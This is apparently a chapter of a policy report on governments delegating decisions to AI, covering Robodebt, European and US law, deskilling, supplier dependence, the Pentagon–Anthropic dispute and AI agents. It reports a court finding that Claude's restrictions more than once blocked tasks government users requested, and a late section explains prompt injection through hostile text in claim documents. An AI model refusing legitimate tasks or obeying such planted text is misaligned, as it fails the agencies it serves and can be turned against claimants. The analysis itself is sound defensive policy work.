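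The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. Adding the two settlements to the full value of the unlawful debts gives about the same figure, but the government never collected A$1 billion of those debts and was never owed it. Refunds and settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, excluding the cost of running and unwinding the scheme.

Some harm can't be undone with money. Beach's settlement includes people who became mentally ill after the death of a relative to which a Robodebt had contributed. In the Netherlands, courts removed children from affected families. One Dutch News article reported more than 1,600 removals, while *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024), published the same month, reported 3,104. The larger figure covers all removals from affected families, including some that may have had causes other than the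 scandal. Of 722 families who had asked for help, 30 had won longer visits, and in 23 cases the children were home again. The Dutch government had promised each wronged parent at least €30,000.

### What a more capable system would have hidden

A better system might have prevented much of this. Software that could read payslips, or check a job's end date with the employer, would not have produced the casual worker's false debt. But the governments would have had the same incentives, and several of the things that eventually exposed these schemes would have been weaker.

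Wrong decisions are easier to discover when the error rate is high. Suppose an agency accuses 10,000 people of fraud, and that everyone wrongly accused appeals, along with one in five of those rightly accused. If 93% of the accusations are wrong, there are 9,440 appeals and 98.5% of them deserve to succeed. A journalist who calls ten of these people will find a scandal. If only 5% of the accusations are wrong, there are 2,400 appeals and 21% deserve to succeed. Far fewer people suffer, but the 500 innocent people who appeal are outnumbered almost four to one by guilty people, and a tired official would have trouble telling them apart.

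Robodebt's errors had a single cause. A claimant could reproduce the false debt with a calculator, a tribunal member could explain in a few pages why the method was unlawful, and the court's eventual declaration covered everybody. A learned model's errors could come from thousands of small weights, and there might be no single rule for a court to strike down. A lawyer would then have to show a pattern across many cases, using records that only the agency holds.

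Language models could make wrong decisions harder to notice and challenge by explaining them persuasively. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, which helped make people suspicious. A language model could write each person a polite, specific letter that cites their bank deposits and answers their likely objections. Many people would pay, even though the letter might get the facts wrong and its reasons might not be the ones that produced the decision. The Ombudsman accepted the defence the department sent him in 2017, and with a language model it could have sent a far more convincing one.

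All of this is conjecture, since no government has run a capable version of Robodebt, and a capable system would also help claimants if their lawyers had one. But it suggests that, although a capability gap didn't cause these failures, a wider one would have made them harder to detect.

### Notice, reasons, appeal and judicial review

Most legal systems give people four ways to correct an official decision: notice, reasons, appeal and judicial review. The agency notifies the person that it has made a decision or is about to, and gives its reasons so that they know what to dispute. On appeal, another official or a tribunal usually looks at the case again and can replace the decision. Judicial review is narrower, because a court considers only whether the agency acted lawfully, but its ruling can bind the agency in every similar case.

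The stages of contesting a decision depend on one another. Broe never received his notice, so he could hardly dispute it. Dutch parents lost their benefits without being given reasons, so those who appealed had to guess what to contest. Australia's tribunal worked well for the few people who reached it, but it took judicial review, in a test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, to end the practice. An agency could check whether people can contest its decisions in practice by measuring how many drop out at each stage.

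### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and, most importantly for public agencies, decisions that a national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human involvement, state their view and contest the result.

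A token human approval could avoid this rule. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score. SCHUFA said that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have had no remedy, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

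The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff almost always follow a risk score. It would fit less well for the Michigan officials who worked through the logic trees by hand, since they were carrying out the steps a machine would. It remains unclear how strongly an official has to rely on a score for this reasoning to apply, and an agency's own override records would be important evidence.

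The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the court explained this right in a case against the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims its method is a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

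An explanation of what change would reverse the decision would have exposed Robodebt at once. A casual worker who earned A$26,000 would have learned that the debt vanished if that income was placed in the fortnights when they earned it. Such an explanation is less useful for a model with thousands of inputs, because hundreds of small changes may each reverse the decision, and whoever writes the explanation picks which to mention.

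Both rulings help individuals who already know about a decision. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on a more hidden system, SyRI, which the Dutch government used to link records from many agencies and pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods, did not tell residents that it had flagged them, and refused to disclose the risk model in case people learned to evade it. Civil rights groups and a trade union challenged the law that authorised it.

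The court decided that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it couldn't verify how the model worked, which signs of risk it used or whether it discriminated, and it held that a law permitting so much intrusion with so little transparency didn't strike a fair balance. The secrecy therefore counted against the government, whereas in Robodebt the burden of proof fell mostly on the people with the least information. The government didn't appeal. Until a few months earlier, Dutch judges were still approving the childcare repayments in individual parents' cases, which suggests that a challenge to a whole programme can succeed where many separate appeals fail.

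### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law, and benefits that someone already receives count as property for this purpose. To decide what process is due, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision about disability benefits. They weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

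Under this test, a more accurate system can justify weaker protection. If the 10,000 fraud accusations involve an average debt of $4,000, and a $300 hearing always reaches the right result, hearings for everyone would cost $3 million. They would save innocent people $37.2 million if 93% of the accusations are wrong, but only $2 million, less than the hearings cost, if 5% are wrong. Courts don't reduce the test to money, and losing $4,000 can mean losing a home. Still, the 500 people wrongly accused by the more accurate system have a weaker claim to a hearing than the 9,300 wrongly accused by the less accurate one, although each has been treated just as badly.

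Secrecy about how a system works can help people challenge its decisions in court. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers take a due process claim to trial because they had no way to check whether the scores on which their jobs partly depended were right. The scores came from a company's confidential software. The school district later settled and agreed not to use unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers. The ruling concerned a trade secret, which a company can reveal. It's less certain how a court would rule on a model whose weights are all public but whose scores still can't be checked by hand.

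US agencies have to give reasons for their decisions. Courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", and in a 1983 case about car safety the Supreme Court required a rational connection between the facts an agency finds and the choice it makes. Courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, and its lawyers can't supply better ones afterwards. The reasons also have to be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

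Legal scholars disagree about whether AI can meet these demands. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing law can accommodate AI. In their view, an agency can give adequate reasons for a machine-learning system by explaining what goal it set, what data it used and how it tested the results. The agency doesn't have to explain each calculation, just as nobody has to explain the physics of a breathalyser before relying on its reading. Courts usually defer to agencies on technical matters, and an accurate system does well under the *Mathews* test.

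Bernard Bell, a law professor at Rutgers University, is more doubtful. In *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (2021), he accepts that AI could make low-level decisions more consistent. But he thinks its opacity and its reliance on unintuitive correlations conflict with three principles of administrative law: that agencies judge people individually by announced criteria, that rules have a rational link to their purpose, and that outsiders can review what agencies do. Suppose a model refuses benefits to people who filled in the form at night, and this does predict fraud. Coglianese and Lehr could defend the model with test results, but Bell would object that the applicants broke no announced rule.

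Coglianese and Lehr give the better account of what US courts would probably allow when a system performs a measurable task and the agency has tested it honestly. Their argument depends on the testing being honest. Officials easily kept the three benefit schemes running, even though the schemes were defective under existing laws or under laws that judges came to read differently. The department that ran Robodebt did not properly evaluate its own pilot. A legal standard that relies on an agency's testing protects people only if someone outside the agency can examine the tests.

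### Regulations drafted with AI

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department's general counsel had reportedly told staff that the department didn't need perfect rules, only "good enough" ones, and that it wanted to produce them much faster. Some staff were alarmed because the department's rules cover matters such as aircraft and pipeline safety.

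Using a model to help draft a regulation isn't unlawful in itself. Ministers and agency heads have long signed texts that other people wrote, and no US statute requires a human to write the first draft. Before most regulations take effect, the agency has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. This gives industry groups, unions and scientists, who are often better informed than the agency, a chance to find mistakes.

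But Bell's doubts apply more strongly here than to benefit claims. An agency can test a claims model on past cases with known outcomes. A new pipeline rule has no known outcomes to test against, and its quality depends largely on the reasoning behind it, so the method Coglianese and Lehr would use to satisfy a court isn't available. If a model writes the justification after officials have picked the outcome, the published reasons may be no more genuine than those given for the census question. And if another model summarises the public's comments and drafts the replies, the agency could answer objections that no official has considered.

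A court would find it hard to detect that officials had signed an AI-drafted rule without understanding it. Judges normally presume that officials did their jobs properly and, since a Supreme Court decision in 1941, have avoided questioning them about how they reached their decisions. Early drafts usually stay out of the record. A challenger would therefore need to find a mistake in the published text, such as a citation to a study that doesn't exist or a clear misreading of a comment. Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, whether or not the officials who sign the rule have understood it.

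## Dependence on suppliers and the loss of in-house skill

A court can end an agency's use of a system, as the Dutch court did with SyRI, but the agency then needs another way to do the work. When an agency first adopts a system, the people who used to do the work are still there, so going back is easy. Going back gets harder every year, usually without any deliberate decision.

### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

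An agency adopts a system to clear a backlog or save money, and gives it the routine cases. Experienced staff then leave or get out of practice, and the agency hires fewer newcomers because the system now does the work they would have learned on. Meanwhile, the agency rebuilds its forms, records and procedures around the system. These changes eventually make going back more expensive than continuing to use the system.

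The evidence for these steps is uneven. Inventories document adoption well, but they don't count the people who could still do the work without the systems. The Dutch student grants office illustrates the rebuilding well, since it had to standardise each earlier step before it could automate the next. Wuttke and colleagues describe most of the sequence, but they argue from theory and leave the question of how dependent governments actually become to policy research.

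A made-up agency shows why the last step can be so expensive. It needs 200 examiners to decide 100,000 claims a year. One experienced examiner can train three newcomers in a year, after which they can train others. If the agency automates the work and keeps 50 examiners, it can be back to 200 in one year. If it keeps 20, it has 80 after one year and needs a second. If it keeps five, it needs three years. In general, an agency that needs *N* examiners and has kept *k* must wait about

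log₄(*N* / *k*) years.

Cutting an agency's in-house experts from 200 to 50 saves 150 salaries and adds a year to the time needed to rebuild the staff. Cutting them from 20 to five causes the same delay but saves only 15 salaries. Keeping the last few experts therefore shortens the recovery at little cost, and an agency that keeps none can't start training new staff without finding experts elsewhere.

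The example is optimistic, because the trainers have no other duties and nobody resigns. Even so, 300,000 claims arrive during the three years, so the agency would probably have to keep running the system it wanted to stop using.

### Measured loss of skill

Staff can lose their skills even if they keep their jobs. The best-known measurement of this comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel but still did some examinations without it. They compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after, 1,443 in total.

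The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a few months of using AI may have been enough to weaken even a well-practised skill.

But the study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. The clinics did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired doctors may have missed more. Even with the AI's help, doctors found growths in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the clinics introduced it. This suggests something else changed too, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

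For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of where they were without the map display. Deciding a disability claim is almost entirely thinking, so these results suggest that benefits staff who rely on automated systems could lose skills they need.

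New staff may never learn the skill. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar programming tool, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster. The exercise was too short to show what happens over a career, but the result is a bad sign for an agency that plans to train its future experts on cases a model has already summarised.

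The closest evidence to office work is *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues of an accounting firm that had relied on its software's automated functions for years. Accountants had lost skills, and both workers and managers could fail to notice. The same could plausibly happen in a government agency, because nobody finds out what an examiner has forgotten while the system keeps working.

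There are no comparable measurements of government officials. The food stamp experiment tested how well caseworkers did without a chatbot, but only once. An agency that repeated such a test each year, with and without the system, would learn whether its staff were losing the ability to work without it. The test would take a few hours per person.

### What an outside supplier controls

An agency that wrote its own rules-based software could at least keep running it. An agency that uses a general-purpose AI system depends on the supplier's continuing decisions as well as on the software.

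| The supplier decides | What can go wrong for an agency | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Which data to train on | It can't trace an error or bias to its source | Testing on its own cases |
| When to update the model | A system it has tested starts behaving differently | A fixed version, by contract or on its own machines |
| When to retire a version | It can't rerun a disputed decision | Its own copy of the model |
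| Which uses to allow | The model refuses a lawful task | Negotiated terms, or a model it can retrain |
| Which test results to share | It relies on scores that say little about its work | A contractual right to test and to see results |

Model retirement matters more in government than in most businesses because official decisions can be reviewed long after they are made. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A first decision on a US disability claim can take several times as long, and appeals come after that. A model that summarised a claimant's file could be retired before a judge asked what the summary had left out. Anthropic has already retired Claude 3.5, one of the models tested on the 500 split appeals, so outside researchers can no longer repeat that test.

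Officials who replace a retired model also have to test everything again, because what they learned about where the old one was unreliable may not apply to the new one.

A supplier can restrict uses of a model by forbidding them in the contract or by training the model to refuse them. The parties can negotiate a contract and a court can interpret it, but a trained refusal takes effect immediately. An official who meets one may be unable to tell whether the model is applying the supplier's policy or has misunderstood the request.

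### What an agency can keep

Contracts can address much of this dependence on suppliers. An agency can ask for a fixed version for a set period, early notice of changes, permission to run and publish its own tests, and its records in a form that another system can read. US procurement guidance already tells agencies to guard against lock-in. But a small county has little power to obtain such terms from a company with millions of customers, and a contract can't make a company support an old model forever.

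An agency that runs a supplier's AI model on its own machines controls where its data goes, but it may not control the model. The supplier can still own the software, limit how the agency uses it and decide what the next version does.

An open-weight model gives the agency more control, because the developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and anyone can download and run it. The agency can keep the same version for ten years, rerun an old decision, remove the random variation between runs and retrain the model if it refuses legitimate tasks. Rystrøm and colleagues add that such models can let public bodies process sensitive data that they couldn't send to a proprietary model.

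However, the developer of an open-weight model usually keeps the training data to itself, so the agency still can't inspect it. The agency also needs its own hardware and people who can run, secure and test the model. Rystrøm and colleagues call this competence "implementation capacity", and agencies that have outsourced their technical work are short of it. An open-weight model makes an agency less dependent on a supplier but more dependent on its own technical staff. That would suit a large tax authority but probably not a small town.

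### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic argued publicly over who sets the limits on a model that the government depends on. The case is military, but no civil agency has had such a public dispute with an AI supplier.

The US Defense Department had used Claude for classified work since 2024, partly through Maven, a system for analysing intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept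 such a term, and the company refused.

Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for weapons that choose and fire on targets without a person confirming each one, and that this use could endanger civilians and American troops. It also argued that mass surveillance could violate citizens' rights. According to 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, the US Department of Defense replied that the law and the military should decide which lawful uses are acceptable, and that a private company shouldn't insert its own standards into the chain of command.

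The department also had a practical complaint. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. A commander can reasonably worry about a tool that might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's worry about reliability is also reasonable, because a user can have the legal right to use a model for a task it does poorly.

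On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports. Civil agencies that used Claude therefore faced losing it over a dispute they had no part in.

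Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about the "supply chain risk" label, which the government had applied to Anthropic under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order let the department stop buying Claude but not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the department under the other law. The majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

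On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

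### How long it took to leave

The department's withdrawal from Claude is unusually good evidence of how hard it is for a government to change suppliers. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. Later that month another official said it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

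Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic by 10 September, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Sources told the BBC, however, that Claude was still supporting operations, including against Iran, until early October, when the department confirmed that this had stopped. A former official told the BBC that such tools are deeply embedded and painful to remove.

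The department had enormous resources, a deadline and several rival suppliers, and it still took about seven months to replace one model with another. A civil agency with simpler systems might be quicker, since it wouldn't have to get a new model onto classified networks. Handing the work back to human analysts would have been a much larger task than changing suppliers, and the dispute did not test whether the department could do it.

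Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. He also said that users preferred the replacements, though he cited no tests. Using several suppliers protects an agency against losing one of them, but it doesn't preserve the skills of staff who have stopped doing the work themselves.

Changing suppliers may not remove the limits either. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic. It said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it later amended the agreement, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

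Each side had power over the other. Anthropic could withhold its consent, and the department couldn't replace Claude quickly. The government could threaten the business Anthropic did with thousands of contractors. A smaller agency would also struggle to replace a supplier that withheld consent, but it wouldn't have the power to threaten the supplier's other business. This is one reason some people propose publicly owned AI.

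### More trust, but less sense of control

The public is also a principal, since governments delegate on its behalf. Wuttke and colleagues tested how people in the United Kingdom react to learning that government has delegated work to AI. They registered their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited 1,201 people from an online panel, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed 1,198 after excluding those who failed both attention checks.

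Each participant read three short texts in random order, about tax administration, welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing defendants on bail. Each text came in one of five versions. One described how human officials do the task now. Another described AI doing it and stressed the benefits. The other three added a paragraph to the AI version about one risk: that government would depend on AI and lose its human capacity, that people couldn't properly contest the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. After each text, participants answered questions about their trust in government, their sense of losing control, and whether the state should use more or less AI.

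Reading about AI's benefits raised trust to 3.71, compared with 3.21 for the text about human officials (a difference of 0.36 standard deviations). The researchers had predicted this increase but had made no prediction about control. The same text also increased people's sense of losing control, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (0.25 standard deviations). Both effects appeared in all three policy areas.

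The texts that mentioned risks had much larger effects on control.

| Version of the text | Sense of losing control (1–7) | Change from human version, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 | – |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 | 0.25 |
| Benefits and dependency | 5.43 | 0.89 |
| Benefits and poor contestability | 5.36 | 0.84 |
| Benefits and poor assessability | 5.43 | 0.88 |

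All three risk texts also lowered trust below the level for human officials, although they described the same benefits. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of their readers wanted the state to use less AI. Among people who read about human officials, 45.4% wanted more AI, compared with 23% of those who read only about its benefits, perhaps because the benefits text described about as much AI as its readers wanted. The paper also reports that 45.4% of the human group felt a lack of control, compared with 81.6% of the dependency group. The repeated 45.4% may be a coincidence or a misprint, so the averages are safer to rely on.

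Wuttke and colleagues take these results as support for "failure by success", the idea that early gains raise the public's trust, but wider use then makes people aware of the risks. By the time trust falls, the agency may already find it hard to go back. The experiment shows that both reactions exist, but not that one follows the other, because different people read the different versions and nobody followed them over time.

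A vignette study of this kind also can't show how people react to AI they deal with themselves. A claimant who gets a correct decision in two days may never think about dependency, and one who gets a false debt notice may react far more strongly than someone reading about it for 30 seconds. The study doesn't measure whether agencies become dependent either, because participants only read about that risk.

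Another weakness of the comparison is that the human version contained no criticism. Some of the fall in trust may therefore come from reading something bad about government and have little to do with AI. A text about human officials who were overworked, inconsistent and hard to challenge might also have lowered trust, and one about human officials who had become much faster might have raised it. Adding those two versions would show how much of each effect is due to AI.

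People's sense of control can also differ from the control they have. A government could alarm the public by mentioning dependency even if it had kept enough examiners to take the work back. Public trust could also rise after a government dismissed its last experts, for as long as the system worked.

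## How risks grow when systems act on their own

A risk score or a draft letter has no effect until someone acts on it. An AI agent can itself request a missing payslip, update the claimant's record, send the letter and order the payment. An agency that uses an agent therefore depends on software for its actions as well as for advice.

### What the official still does

A simple way to describe a system's autonomy is by what it leaves to the official.

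| Degree of autonomy | What the official does | Example: a housing benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Official chooses | Decides, using the system's information or options | Reads a summary of the file and decides the claim |
| Official approves each step | Confirms every action before the system takes it | Agrees to a request for payslips, then to an income figure, then to a letter |
| Official approves the result | Checks the finished work before it takes effect | Signs a complete decision that the agent prepared |
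| Official is told afterwards | Sees a record of what the system has done | Gets a weekly list of claims that the agent decided and paid |

A system can have different degrees of autonomy for different kinds of action. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a project page from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), distinguishes between accessing information, performing actions and obtaining a person's approval or signature. Permission to look something up shouldn't imply permission to change it. For example, an agency could let an agent read addresses freely, require approval before it changes one, and leave every refusal to an official.

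The Dutch speeding fines show that informing officials after a system has acted is not new, but that software could only follow steps that people had written. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) explains that a person sets an agentic system's goal and limits rather than directing each step. The agency therefore gives up choosing the steps as well as checking each one.

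Officials keep the most control over an agent by approving each step, but this takes a lot of time. If an agent takes 50 steps on a claim and an official spends 20 seconds approving each one, the official spends about 17 minutes per claim, or about 2,800 hours on 10,000 claims. An agency that bought the agent to save time will be tempted to approve only the results. But an official who rejects a result can't undo some of the earlier steps, such as a letter the agent sent to the applicant's employer.

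### Agents in government so far

Estonia's Bürokratt is still mostly a way to find information. *Burokratt* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists it in 22 public-sector service environments as of March 2026. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, it answers from sources that each institution selects and passes the user to a person when it can't help. It can't yet file applications or make bookings, though both are planned. No official has to approve an answer before a citizen reads it, so Bürokratt already has a lot of autonomy, but only over what it tells people. RIA's project to prepare for agents that act on people's behalf has a budget of €1 million, runs until April 2028 and will test one selected process.

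Ukraine has gone a little further with its assistant, Diia.AI. It launched with one service, which lets people get an income certificate in a chat, according to PEX Network's *Ukraine launches world’s first government AI agent for digital public services*. A mistake could still matter to someone who needs the certificate for a loan, but the task is narrow and easy to check against the state's records.

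In August 2026, Malaysia began a public test of an agent in its MyGOV app that is meant to help people complete transactions across agencies (Entrepreneur Asia Pacific, *Malaysia Tests Agentic AI on MyGOV to Help Complete Government Transactions*). The app's first chatbot lasted less than a day after a technology site tested it in August 2025. Among other mistakes, it described the most senior official at the digital ministry as a famous Filipino actor and model. *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (Wong, 2026) reports that the new version also makes mistakes.

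The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In May 2026 its government launched four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, and aimed to move half of government operations and services to AI within two years. The Dubai Media Office describes the procurement agent as supporting procurement teams, which suggests that officials still make or approve the decisions. In the longer term, the government wants AI to execute decisions in real time "without human intervention", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*. Ministers and heads of agencies will be assessed partly on how fast they adopt AI, which gives them a reason to remove approval steps, much as expected savings gave Australian officials a reason to keep Robodebt running.

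In the United Kingdom, Anthropic announced in January 2026 that it would help build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, that guides people through official processes, starting with finding work. The government plans to trial agents from 2027 and evaluate them before each new stage, according to Neowin's *UK to trial AI agents for public services, starting in 2027*. Three British police forces already use an agent called Bobbi to answer questions from the public. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Coming for Government’s Hold Music* reports that Bobbi resolved 82% of queries in its first week without passing them to a person. This figure measures saved labour better than accuracy, because a query can end without reaching a person even if the agent answered it incorrectly.

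The services now in use mostly answer questions or handle routine paperwork, and the larger claims are about the future, so there is little direct evidence of how government agents fail. The case for expecting more risk rests on arithmetic, tests by AI companies and past failures of simpler software.

### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *r*, and the task has *n* steps. The chance that it gets every step right is

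*r*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | All of 50 steps right | All of 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would make at least one mistake in nearly two thirds of 100-step tasks. To finish 99% of such tasks without a mistake, it could average only one error per 10,000 steps.

The formula assumes that the agent never corrects itself and that one error doesn't make another more or less likely. It also counts any mistake as a failure, although some mistakes are harmless.

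Current agents correct themselves by rereading their work and trying another way when a tool returns an error. If an agent with 99% reliability per step found and fixed 80% of its errors, its effective reliability would be 99.8%, and it would complete 100 steps without an uncorrected error 82% of the time instead of 37%. Agents have also become better at long tasks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the end of the year, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They would be unlikely to do this if they made mistakes in 1% of their steps and never fixed them.

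Programming makes it unusually easy for an agent to correct its own mistakes. A faulty program often fails to run, and a test can show where the fault is. But if an agent enters 2023 instead of 2024 as the year a job ended, the benefits database accepts it, and nothing prompts the agent to check it. This may be why the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested mostly coped with broken tools but could still fail when someone reworded an instruction. An agency shouldn't assume that an agent that succeeds at programming will also succeed with the agency's files.

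Errors also tend to cluster. An agent could have the same 99% average reliability per step but make all its mistakes on 5% of claims, where it gets one step in five wrong. It would complete 95% of 100-step claims without a mistake, compared with 37% if the errors were independent, but each of the remaining claims would contain about 20 errors. Those errors may all come from one early misreading, and they could be consistent enough with each other to look convincing. If the agent misreads a job's end date, it calculates the wrong income, finds an overpayment that doesn't exist and writes a letter that correctly describes the wrong calculation. An official who checks only the letter's arithmetic will approve it.

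The independent model therefore overestimates how many claims go wrong, at least for today's best agents, and underestimates how bad the failures are. An agency can tell which pattern its errors follow by counting errors per claim as well as per step.

### Damage before anyone looks

When an official approves a result, a wrong decision can wait in a queue without hurting anybody. When the official is told afterwards, the damage depends on how long it takes someone to notice:

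wrong actions = actions per day × share that are wrong × days until someone stops them.

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 2% wrong will take 600 wrong actions in 30 days. If a fault raises the error rate to 20% and nobody notices for 30 days, it will take 6,000. The agency can halve the damage by halving either the error rate or the time it takes to notice the fault. Noticing faults sooner is often the safer choice, because the agency doesn't have to know in advance what the fault will be.

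The formula counts every action equally, but some are much harder to undo than others. An agency can easily delete a draft, and it can reverse a change to a record if nobody has relied on it in the meantime. But it may be unable to recover a payment to the wrong person, and it cannot undo the disclosure of a medical history to a stranger.

An agent's permissions set the worst it can do, while its reliability affects how often something bad happens. A chatbot that can only answer questions can mislead people, as New York's did. With access to a payment system, the same model could pay the wrong people. Permissions can also be more dangerous together than apart. An agent that can read medical records and email people outside the agency can send a claimant's diagnosis to a former employer by mistake, which it couldn't do with only one of those permissions.

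Agents are most useful when they have several permissions, because they save time largely by moving information between systems that don't work well together. This is another instance of the governor's dilemma, since every permission the agency withholds leaves some of the work to officials.

### Hostile text in documents

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text. If a medical report contains the sentence "approve this claim", a model may treat it as an instruction, though an official would know that it has no authority. Computer scientists call this prompt injection, and it affects any agency whose AI agents read documents from the public.

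Developers train models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, which makes these attacks less likely to work but doesn't prevent every one. If an agent only summarises files for an official, a successful attack would probably produce a misleading summary. If the agent can change records or make payments, the person who wrote the document may be able to use some of the agency's permissions. The attacker doesn't need to break into the agency's computers, because the agency itself gives the document to the agent.

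Testing on past claims says little about this risk. An ordinary error rate describes how often a system fails on cases that arrive for normal reasons, but an attacker chooses the case and can keep trying. If a hostile document has a one in 1,000 chance of redirecting the agent, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 documents succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An agency that could tolerate one accidental failure in 1,000 claims may not be able to tolerate the same failure rate against deliberate fraud. Human reviewers may not help much if they see the AI agent's account of a document rather than the document itself.

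### Who answers for many small choices

When one official signs a decision, it is clear who has to justify it. An AI agent makes a long series of minor choices, and Rystrøm and colleagues expect this to make outcomes harder to attribute to anyone, because responsibility moves from a single decision to a continuing process.

*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary city that buys a platform to coordinate traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budgets. After some early gains, the city lets the platform set its own intermediate objectives. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. Police patrols increase where officers have recorded more incidents, the extra patrols record still more, and the platform counts these as evidence that the patrols were needed. No single decision is clearly wrong,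 and no official can fully explain how the platform balanced the city's goals. Residents complain to their elected representatives, but the priorities they object to were settled when the city designed and authorised the system.

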